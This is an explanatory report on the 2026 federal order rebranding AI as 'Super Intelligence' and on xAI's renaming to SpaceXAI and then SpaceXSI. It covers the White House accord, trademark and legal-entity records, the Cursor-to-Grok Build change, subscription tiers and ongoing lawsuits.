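Companies may still notice the new term, which Wiley expects to appear in solicitations (agencies' invitations to bid for work), guidance and other procurement papers. State laws, international standards and companies' own policies will continue to refer to AI. Dickey, a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may cover the same systems in one setting but not in another. SpaceXAI sold a version of Grok to government customers, so its sales staff would probably have come across "SI" in new federal paperwork, but they could still have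 bid for the work under the name SpaceXAI.

On 8 October, Trump wrote on Truth Social that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", as Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reported. The post had no legal force, but a company that depends on federal contracts and licences might feel political pressure to comply. Musk had announced his decision four days earlier, so the post can't explain it.

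Later in October, Trump promised to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) noted that he had left open whether the change would extend beyond the federal government.

### The executives' accord

Hours before signing the order, Trump discussed the risks of AI with nearly two dozen technology leaders over lunch at the White House, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The same day, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

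The six were Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mills gives this list, and Stanciuc saw the same names on a page that Trump posted on Truth Social. Stanciuc describes the page as part of the executive order, but this is probably a mistake. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the executives' accord was a separate document. Musk's name on the page is therefore probably not evidence that he agreed to the new vocabulary.

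In the accord, the companies agreed to internal safety controls on their frontier models (their most capable ones), including monitoring and ways of fixing problems. They also agreed to have those controls independently assessed and to have their boards oversee risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these commitments concerns what a company calls its technology, although the accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title.

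The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

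Mills, Stanciuc and Open Magazine all still called Musk's company xAI in their reports on the accord, although it had been SpaceXAI since July and he was about to rename it again.

### What researchers mean by superintelligence

AI researchers used the word "superintelligence" long before the order, normally without a space or capitals. They use it to mean a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. "Artificial intelligence" is a much wider term for a kind of technology, regardless of how capable a particular system is. A chess program that beats every human player is AI, but it is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

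People can reasonably disagree about how close the best models of 2026 are to that level, but nobody would argue that a spam filter has reached it. If both are called "Super Intelligence", readers can no longer tell from the term which systems might outperform people at almost everything, and many of the most serious warnings are about those systems.

Two statements quoted by Giella show the difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which researchers mean an extremely powerful kind of system. Under the order's definition, his ban would include spam filters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a warning that makes little sense if the word covers software that recommends films.

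The capitals and the space in "Super Intelligence" could in principle distinguish the two meanings, but they make no difference in speech and are unreliable in print. Dickey's article, for example, has "super intelligence" in the text and "superintelligence" in the summary above it.

### The case for the new term

Trump's main objection to "artificial" is that people may take it to mean "fake". Mills quotes him calling the technology "actually amazing". On 4 December, Trump called "super" a much more accurate term, though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

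The order makes the argument in more detail, contrasting the systems of 2026 with what people imagined when the term "Artificial Intelligence" first came into use. John McCarthy, a computer scientist, used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order says that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. It says they help people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible, so a name that suggests mere imitation understates what they can do.

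This argument has some merit. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", which is true of AI, but it can also mean "not genuine", as in an artificial smile. Someone who hears the second meaning may underestimate what the systems can do. But this is a better argument for dropping "artificial" than for adopting "super", and it applies to frontier systems, not to everything the order renames. Lieu's rule would avoid the second problem by reserving the term for models near or above the bar.

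Some people in the industry supported the change. Huang defended the term and Trump's reasons for it in an interview with Bloomberg on 14 October, and Zuckerberg used it on a call with investors. Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, told Giella that it reflected a shift already under way from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems. His claim is about where AI is going, and Terrill (2026) reports a similar point as a criticism in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, where some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

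Others thought accuracy was irrelevant. Hendrix connects the change to Trump's wish to appear dominant and quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". Liam Lafferty, the founder of a software company, worried that the rebranding would distract from privacy, security and accountability when something goes wrong.

### How agencies have complied

The State Department went furthest in adopting the new term in its own rules. In October it sent staff a cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The White House was still using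 the old term on 8 October, the day Trump called people who used it the enemy.

By early December, officials were mostly following the order, but Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the websites of several major agencies. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, introduces it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

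The second case looks less like disobedience than the first. Some research projects have names that would be awkward to change. AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", would lose its first letter. If agencies leave such names alone, they could presumably have kept writing "SpaceXAI" too.

Some officials have insisted on the term in conversation. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, and then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

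On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one requiring state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Both orders can be in force at once because each applies only to its own government's agencies. A company that deals with both governments may therefore receive letters that use different terms for the same product.

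## October 2026: SpaceXAI becomes SpaceXSI

On Sunday, 4 October 2026, five days after Trump signed the September order, Musk posted three lines on X: "No more AI", "SI" and "It's better". Frank (2026) reproduced the post in full in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*. The post did not mention the company, but when a user then asked Musk whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change."

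The identification number of a post on X includes the time it was posted. Based on those numbers, the first of these two posts went up at about 3:40 a.m. Texas time and the reply about 28 minutes later. Musk announced the company's second new name of the year before dawn on a Sunday, in answer to a user's question. The posts don't show whether he had discussed the name with anyone at the company beforehand.

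He gave no timeline or further details, and SpaceXAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. By that afternoon, at least one headline presented the change as a fact: *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). The article's summary, however, says only that SpaceXAI "will become" SpaceXSI.

TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026) was more cautious. Its writer, Rob Thubron, found on 5 October that the company's website and X account still used the old name. He added that Musk does not always do what he says he will, citing a cage fight with Mark Zuckerberg that never took place.

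### The trademark application

Thubron's doubt was reasonable, but SpaceXAI LLC had already applied for the US trademark SPACEXSI on 4 October, the day of Musk's reply.

The speed of the application is poor evidence that the company had planned the name in advance, because it had good reason to hurry. Once Musk had mentioned the new name in public, anyone could have tried to claim it first. If the trademark office eventually registers a name, the applicant's priority over later users generally goes back to the day it applied. SpaceX had been just as quick in May, when it applied for SPACEXAI on the day Musk announced that name.

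The parent company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., applied for the SPACEXAI trademark in May, according to the USPTO, but in October the subsidiary applied for its own new name. This makes the choice of applicant in May look less significant than it did at the time. SpaceX may have wanted to hold the name itself because the subsidiary was still called X.AI LLC, or it may not have cared much which of its companies applied, since it could transfer the trademark between them later.

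### From @SpaceXAI to @SpaceXSI

On 10 October, Musk posted a screenshot of the company's X account with the name SpaceX Super Intelligence and the handle @SpaceXSI. The account had changed within six days of his reply, compared with two months after he announced the SpaceXAI name.

In July the company had used SpaceXAI as both the name and the handle of the account, as Engadget's copy of the announcement shows. In October it used SpaceX Super Intelligence as the name and SpaceXSI as the handle, which is why reports differ on the company's new name, though both forms are correct.

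The date is uncertain because two Chinese reports disagree about it. *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026), a short item in the newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), dates the screenshot to 10 October, local time. *马斯克宣布：SpaceXAI已更名为SpaceXSI* (2026), an item on the financial website 东方财富网 (East Money), dates it to 11 October, also "local time". The two items appeared within five minutes of each other on the afternoon of 11 October, China time.

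Time zones probably explain the difference. China is 13 hours ahead of Texas in October, so anything Musk posted after 11 a.m. on the 10th in Texas is dated the 11th in Beijing. The second item probably gives the Beijing date and labels it "local time" without converting it.

The earlier date is better supported, although the item could be literally correct. It appeared at 3:40 p.m. in China, which was 2:40 a.m. in Texas, so Musk would have had to post the screenshot between midnight and 2:40 a.m. The account was also already available at @SpaceXSI on 10 October. In addition, the item paraphrases Musk's words of 4 October but presents them as a quotation. It has him saying that "we" would rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, which is a fair summary of the question and his answer but not what he wrote.

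### The website and the contracts

By 13 October, the company's website and legal terms used the SpaceXSI brand. The X Subscription Cursor Addendum, one of those legal documents, is dated 7 October, three days before Musk posted the screenshot. The company may have put the new name into its contracts before it changed the X account, or updated the wording later without changing the date.

The company was using its new legal name by 27 October, when it updated its consumer and business terms. The consumer terms are an agreement between users and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which is registered in Nevada and has its main office in Austin, Texas. The business terms name the same company.

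A customer's contract is with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, not with its parent, SpaceX, though the name could easily suggest otherwise. The consumer terms call SpaceX, X and Cursor (a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought in August) "corporate affiliates" of the company, which means that they are separate companies in the same group. The new legal name does not make SpaceX responsible for the contract.

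The business terms mention "an SpaceXSI online purchase confirmation", where "a" would be correct. xAI's business terms of 12 May had "an xAI online purchase confirmation", so the company seems to have replaced the name throughout without changing the words around it.

This may be why "artificial intelligence" survived too. More than three weeks after Musk wrote "No more AI", the company still described itself to consumers as "working on building artificial intelligence". It also told them that it might label Grok's output as "generated or altered by artificial intelligence". The business terms forbid customers to train "artificial intelligence systems" on that output without the company's agreement. The lawyers had a good reason to keep the old term, since state laws still use it and a new one could cause disputes about what a clause covers.

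### Whether the order required the change

The company's new name matches the vocabulary of the September order, which applies only to federal agencies. Some accounts say that the company took the name in accordance with the order, which could be misread as saying that the order required the change.

*Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (Sunil, 2026) correctly reports that Musk made the announcement after Trump had directed federal agencies to use the term. Chu's headline mentions a "Trump directive" but doesn't specify who had to follow it, so a reader could assume it applied to Musk.

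The summary of Frank's article goes further and says the name changed because Trump had asked technology companies to rebrand artificial intelligence. Neither the order nor the accord that Musk signed on the same day contains such a request. Trump may have made one in person, since Musk spoke to reporters alongside him at the White House on 29 September. A week earlier, Trump had also told the UN that he hoped the world's documents would adopt the term. But Musk could have ignored either a private request or a stated hope.

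Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed the same accord as Musk. OpenAI still had "AI" in its name in December. Zuckerberg had reportedly started saying "super intelligence", but Thubron noted that he had not announced that Meta AI would become Meta SI. If the order had applied to private companies, OpenAI and Meta AI might have had to change their names.

Even so, the order almost certainly prompted the change. Musk had announced the name SpaceXAI in May, so he evidently had no objection to "AI" then, and the company had used the name for only three months. In October he adopted the abbreviation that the order had introduced five days earlier. Nothing else that happened in those five days seems likely to explain his choice.

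### Musk's reasons and the reactions

Musk's own explanation was that the term SI is "better", but he did not say why. He did not mention Trump or the order in the post or his reply.

He may just have liked the term. This is believable because he had already given up Twitter, a far better-known name, for a letter he had been fond of since the 1990s. It would also fit how the decision was made. After an early-morning post, a user made a suggestion and he agreed immediately.

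A less flattering explanation is that he wanted to please the president. SpaceX depended heavily on federal decisions. In October it was still waiting for the FCC to rule on its data-centre satellites, and it was selling a version of Grok to the government. Trump cared a lot about the new term, and using it in a company name was an easy and very visible way to support him.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. It shows that Musk had something to gain, but not that he was thinking about it. The FCC approved the satellites in November, and there is no sign that the name affected the approval. Trump's "THE ENEMY" post came too late to explain the decision. At most, it could have led the company to make the change sooner, since Musk posted the screenshot of the renamed account two days later.

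The two explanations are also compatible, since Musk could have liked the term and known that it would please Trump. The evidence nearly rules out a thorough conversion to the new vocabulary, because the company's own contracts kept the old one.

The critics were more interested in the name itself. Thubron opened his article with "WTF?!" and compared Musk with Zuckerberg, who had renamed Facebook as Meta because he expected the metaverse, a shared virtual world, to be the future. Thubron did not consider this one of Zuckerberg's best predictions. He also thought another new name so soon after July could confuse a lot of people. He doubted that many people besides Musk, Zuckerberg and the agencies that had to would ever say "super intelligence".

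The comparison with Meta is a little unfair. Zuckerberg named his whole company after a technology that was still mostly a plan, while Musk used a new term for what a subsidiary already made. The parent company's name will be unaffected if "super intelligence" goes out of fashion. Thubron's point about confusion is stronger, since some reports on the White House accord still used the name from before the July change.

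Frank, who writes for the car website Jalopnik, joked that the new name "rolls off the tongue like Lake Amerigo Vespucci". SpaceXSI has as many syllables as SpaceXAI, but it is harder to say because an S is harder to pronounce after an X than an A is.

The new name also dropped "xAI" and kept only the name of the buyer, SpaceX. Customers who knew either company could recognise "SpaceXAI", because it contained both names, which shared the X. Losing that advantage makes it less likely that Musk chose "SpaceXSI" for ordinary marketing reasons.

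The supporters discussed the term "super intelligence" rather than the company. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended Trump's use of the term in mid-October. Still, anyone who agrees with Trump that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake has a reason to prefer the name SpaceXSI.

However, a customer who knows what researchers mean by "superintelligence" could take the name SpaceX Super Intelligence as a claim that the company has built such a system, or is at least close to building one. In April, the company's president had told staff that it was "clearly behind" its competitors.

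### How many times the name changed

The brand was xAI until 6 July, SpaceXAI until 10 October and SpaceXSI after that. The company confirmed both changes on its X account.

The legal name is harder. Contracts and trademark files show what a company called itself on a particular day, but they don't always show how it came by the name. There are four main names to account for:

| Legal name | Dates in the records | How it followed from the one before |
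|---|---|---|
| X.AI Corp. | From 9 March 2023 | |
| X.AI LLC | 14 February 2025 to 12 May 2026 | Probably a separate company |
| SpaceXAI LLC | 4 October 2026 | Probably a change of name |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | From 27 October 2026 | Probably a change of name |

Of the three name changes the list suggests, the one from X.AI Corp. to X.AI LLC is doubtful. The Canadian trademark office, CIPO, lists X.AI Corp. as the old owner of XAI GROK and X.AI LLC as the current one, which could mean either a change of name or a transfer between companies. But X.AI Corp. owned X.AI LLC, and in 2025 Ex Populus sued both of them in the same case. They were therefore separate companies, so the trademark must have passed from one to the other.

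X.AI LLC was already the contracting company in xAI's consumer terms of 14 February 2025, so this step also happened before 2026. Six weeks earlier, the terms had named "xAI, L.L.C." instead. If that was the same company, its legal name also changed in early 2025, a step that the usual list of four names leaves out.

The evidence for the two changes in 2026 is stronger, and the second happened between 4 and 27 October. The records confirm all three names but do not prove that a single company used them. Grok's uninterrupted service doesn't prove this either, because the consumer terms of 27 October allow the company to transfer its contracts to another company without asking users.

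A change of name is by far the simplest explanation. Setting up a new company each time would have meant moving the contracts, licences and trademarks twice in less than six months, for no obvious benefit. Nevada's register could show whether the company only changed its name, because a company keeps its registration number there when it does so.

Grok's developer changed its brand twice in 2026, which is confirmed, and very likely changed its legal name twice. These counts exclude the group's holding company, which went from X.AI Holdings Corp. to X.AI Holdings LLC in the February merger, because a different company supplied Grok. The figure of three legal changes is correct only if it includes the move from X.AI Corp. to X.AI LLC, which had happened by February 2025 and was probably not a change of name.

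## What changed for products and the brand by December 2026

The company's two rebrands changed little for users of its products. Grok, X and Grokipedia kept their names, and the company's website stayed at the same address. SpaceXSI did rename Cursor, the AI coding tool that SpaceX bought in August, to Grok Build on 30 November. It wanted its coding tools under the Grok brand, a reason that would have applied equally if the company had still been called xAI.

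| | Before 6 July | After 6 July | Early December | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company brand | xAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXSI | Nothing |
| Logo | xAI's own | Modelled on SpaceX's | SpaceX's standard logo | Nothing |
| Chatbot and models | Grok | Grok | Grok | Nothing |
| Chatbot's website and apps | grok.com, Grok | grok.com, Grok | grok.com, Grok | Nothing |
| Social network | X | X | X | Nothing |
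| Encyclopedia | Grokipedia | Grokipedia | Grokipedia | Nothing |
| Data centres | Colossus | Colossus | Colossus | Nothing |
| Company website | x.ai | x.ai | x.ai, also spacexsi.com | Nothing |
| Developer console and documentation | On x.ai | On x.ai | On x.ai | Nothing |
| Hugging Face account | xai-org | xai-org | xai-org | Nothing |
| Terminal coding tool | Grok Build | Grok Build | Grok Build | Nothing |
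| Code editor | Cursor | Cursor | Grok Build | Write @Build instead of @Cursor |

### Products that kept their names

On 10 November, the footer of SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) had the legal name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and a link to @SpaceXSI, but the products it listed were Chat, Build, Imagine, Voice, Bot and Grokipedia. The chatbot was still at grok.com, its account on X was still @grok, and X still had a Grok tab.

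The mobile apps kept their name too. Google's app store uses a identifier for each Android app that the developer cannot change after publishing. Grok's was still ai.x.grok, the company's web address backwards followed by the product name. To use its new name in the identifier, SpaceXSI would have had to publish a second app and ask everyone to install it.

The data centres in the Memphis area also kept the name Colossus, and the company's website had a page about them under that name.

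The only product name that needed attention was "xAI Gov", the version of Grok for government customers. By November the website's menu had an item labelled only "Government", next to "Business". This may just be a short menu label, so it doesn't prove that the company had dropped the old name.

### Web addresses, code and licences

The page announcing The X Subscription has "SpaceXSI" in its title, but its canonical address, the one search engines should list, is on x.ai. By early December the company also had spacexsi.com, though it is unclear which of the two addresses redirects to the other. Visitors could still use old links and bookmarks as long as x.ai kept working.

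The developer console, where programmers manage their access to Grok's API, was at console.x.ai, and the documentation was at docs.x.ai. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) referred to the "SpaceXAI console" in July, when Grok 4.5 came out. By November the website had the label "API Console", which doesn't include the company's name.

Old addresses matter more to developers than to other users because developers write them into their programs. A copy on GitHub of the code for Grok's command-line tool contains a mix of old and new names. In the instructions, SpaceXAI says the code comes from "the SpaceXAI monorepo", a single large store for a company's code. The installation command downloads the tool from x.ai, and users run it by typing "grok". Changing the download address could break developers' installation scripts, while changing the brand name in the text would not.

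The same is true of xai-org, the company's account on Hugging Face. Each model's address begins with the account name, so a program that downloads a Grok model contains "xai-org". The site would probably redirect old addresses if SpaceXSI renamed the account, but keeping the name was safer.

The model licence was renamed the SpaceXSI Community License Agreement. The new name does not by itself change what developers may do with a model they already have. They should keep the licence that came with it, since those are the terms they accepted, and read the current one before downloading another.

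The logo changed in July and again in October, when the company adopted SpaceX's standard logo. Only people who reproduce the logo, such as business partners, had reason to act. The October change also made it harder to tell the subsidiary from its parent, SpaceX.

### The X Subscription

SpaceXSI announced The X Subscription on 12 October, two days after its X account took the new name. Despite the timing, the company must have been working on the plans while it was still SpaceXAI, because a recording that showed them was online before Musk agreed to the name SpaceXSI on 4 October.

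The subscription combines Grok, Grok Bot (AI agents that carry out work for the user), Cursor and X Premium, the paid version of X. It has five tiers. SpaceXSI measures the Grok usage in each paid tier as a multiple of what the Plus plan includes, which makes it possible to compare their value:

| Plan | Price per month | Grok usage | Price per unit of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | |
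| Plus | $8 | 1 | $8.00 |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | $7.50 |
| Super | $100 | 15 | $6.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | $4.00 |

Larger plans include only slightly more usage for the money, except Ultra, which costs twice as much as Super and includes more than three times the usage.

A subscriber's allowance covers the Grok apps, X and Cursor, so using most of it for coding leaves less for the chatbot.

The Premium plan costs $30 a month and includes the benefits of SuperGrok (the main paid plan for Grok), Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which used to cost $90 a month together. A person who paid for all three could therefore save $60 a month. SuperGrok alone had cost $30, so its subscribers could get the other two at no extra cost.

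The offer is less attractive to programmers who prefer other companies' models, such as Claude. On the new plans, they need at least Premium to use those models in Cursor, and they pay for that usage separately at the list prices for developers. If they rarely use Grok, they might gain little from a large allowance of it.

SpaceXSI let existing subscribers to SuperGrok, Cursor and X Premium keep their plans, prices and features. Those who wanted to switch could do so in their billing settings once the option appeared there, and would get a refund for the unused part of their old plan.

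*One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) describes SpaceX as wanting to charge customers for their coding tool, chatbot and social media account on a single bill. The company named the plan after the social network X rather than SpaceXSI, and called the $30 tier "Premium", although X Premium was already the name of an older, cheaper plan. This will probably confuse more subscribers than the change from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

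### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with AI agents that can write and change software. Anysphere built it from VS Code, Microsoft's editor. On 21 April, xAI announced a deal that let SpaceX either buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. On 16 June, SpaceX chose to buy Anysphere. It paid in its own shares and completed the purchase on 14 August.

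Cursor gave its need for computing power as the main reason for the sale. SpaceX could offer "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" to train AI models, and Cursor expected to build better models that would cost less to run. Cursor's statement says the April partnership was with SpaceXAI, although the company was still called xAI at the time.

*Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million of revenue between the closing and the end of September. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $4.6 billion, and SpaceX paid roughly 13 times that. SpaceX therefore had a lot of revenue to lose if customers disliked what it did with the product.

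### From Cursor to Grok Build

xAI first used the name Grok Build in May 2026 for a coding agent that programmers run in a terminal, a window in which they type commands. Cursor was a separate product, and in July Axios still listed the two separately among the places where people could use Grok 4.5. On 30 November, SpaceXSI gave both the same name. An article from the summer about "Grok Build" is therefore about the terminal tool alone, while one from December may be about the editor.

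The company was probably considering moving Cursor to the Grok brand before it took the name SpaceXSI. Daily News' *AI Coding Startup Cursor Reportedly Faces Rebranding Following SpaceX Acquisition* described the move while the purchase was still awaiting approval, at least seven weeks before Musk mentioned SpaceXSI. The site is a weak source and said the decision was not final, but its report turned out to be right.

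*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app, with the same logo, and that existing users' editor, agent sessions and third-party models continued to work. Developers who call on the tool by writing "@Cursor" had to switch to "@Build" by 7 December, a small task but the only one in the series of name changes that users could not ignore.

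Although SpaceXSI gave up Cursor's name, it began running its older terminal tool on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. The tool kept its own name and interface. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) credits the harness with making Cursor popular.

SpaceXSI also released a faster version on the same day. It said it had rewritten the product from scratch, making it three to ten times as fast and reducing its memory use. The more detailed accounts mostly cover the Agents Window, where programmers manage their AI agents. 凤凰网 reports that this window no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, responds three times as fast and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. The window was still in open beta, so people who worked mainly in the editor may have noticed less of a difference.

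A small team of engineers, product managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to do the rewrite in a few weeks, though they had expected it to take several months. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, considers these changes much more important than the name. He argues that checking software is becoming the main bottleneck now that agents can write so much of it.

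Having Grok in its name makes the product look less neutral about which company's model developers use, even if it runs the same models as before. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral. SpaceXSI seems to have anticipated this disadvantage. It added models from Anthropic and Google to the terminal tool, along with several open-weight models, which anyone can download, and let users import their settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

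OpenAI was a more serious problem. In August it said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, citing its experience of Musk's companies "violating contracts". It then extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and lifted the restriction on 2 December. Cursor's users nearly lost some of their models because of who had bought the company, and that risk began more than three months before the product became Grok Build.

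### Contracts, debts and lawsuits under a new legal name

Grok's developer very probably only changed its legal name, so it kept its contracts, debts and lawsuits.

Most customers therefore don't need to do anything. A business that pays by invoice may need to update the supplier's name in its records, but should check that the request is genuine, because fraudsters sometimes use a company's name change to send new bank details. The new terms of 27 October are separate from the name change, and a customer's rights depend on what those terms contain.

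A name change may give secured lenders a little more work, though it would not alter the debt itself. A secured lender has a claim on some of the borrower's assets and files a public notice of that claim under the borrower's legal name. If the name changes so much that a search no longer finds the notice, US law generally gives the lender four months to correct it. If the lender misses that deadline, the notice still protects its claim on assets the borrower already had by then, but not on those acquired later. xAI's borrowing in 2025 included secured notes and loans, so its lenders had a reason to track the name of any company that had pledged assets to them.

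In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups sued xAI over the turbines at its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis. They allege that the company was running the data centre illegally, without permits required by the federal Clean Air Act. In July, Reuters reported that the site had 59 gas turbines, with potential emissions far above the level at which the law requires such permits.

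The company's brand has changed twice since the NAACP sued, but the plaintiffs do not have to start the case again. If a defendant has changed its legal name, the parties can tell the court and ask it to correct the case title. Any order or penalty would bind the company under its new name. If a different company in the corporate group owns or operates the turbines and has kept its name, the change does not affect its legal position.

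The new name does not help as a defence, because the need for a permit depends on the turbines and their emissions. Having "SpaceX" in the subsidiary's name also does not make SpaceX a defendant. The NAACP would still need legal grounds to hold the parent company responsible.

Even a real dissolution would not have ended the case, because state laws generally let people pursue claims against a dissolved company for some time. Federal court rules also allow a case to continue when a defendant transfers its business to another company.

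The wider group also carried over many other disputes, and renaming a subsidiary could not reduce the money set aside for them. Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million in August for probable litigation costs. The cases concerned privacy, patents, content moderation and sexualised fake images made with Grok.

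### Names in SpaceX's accounts and in the press

SpaceX's latest quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), covers the three months to 30 September and shows the parent's legal name and share symbol unchanged on its cover. The report renames the Artificial Intelligence segment Super Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), although the quarter ended four days before Musk announced SpaceXSI.

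SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" segment is much broader than its name suggests, so its total revenue does not show investors how well Grok is selling. Of the segment's $7.56 billion in revenue, $538 million, or about 7%, came from advertising. Some also came from Anthropic and Google, competitors that rented computing capacity to run their own models.

Financial journalists used the old and new terms together. Gerut (2026) used "AI revenue" in the headline and "SI revenue" in the text of *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. EconoTimes put "AI Segment" in its headline and "Super Intelligence" in the line below. Both probably expected readers to recognise "AI" more quickly.

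None of seven headlines about Grok Build from 30 November to early December used "SpaceXSI", a small sign that the company's own name had not caught on. Five named SpaceX, one named Musk and one named neither. This is partly because SpaceX had bought Cursor, so the parent company was the obvious one to name, but editors also seem to have thought that more readers would know it.

The new name was more common in the articles themselves. AlternativeTo, Faisal and 凤凰网 all used SpaceXSI, and Faisal explained it as "SpaceX's AI unit". In October, Smith had introduced the company as "the AI unit formerly known as xAI", without mentioning SpaceXAI. That made sense for readers, since the company had been called xAI for three years and SpaceXAI for three months.

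Some publishers were still using the name SpaceXAI in December. 环球网's *SpaceX整合AI编程版图* (2026), a Chinese report on the renaming of Cursor, appeared on the news site Sina on 1 December. Its topic tag for the company was "SpaceXAI（原xAI）", meaning "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". The company had become SpaceXSI more than seven weeks earlier.
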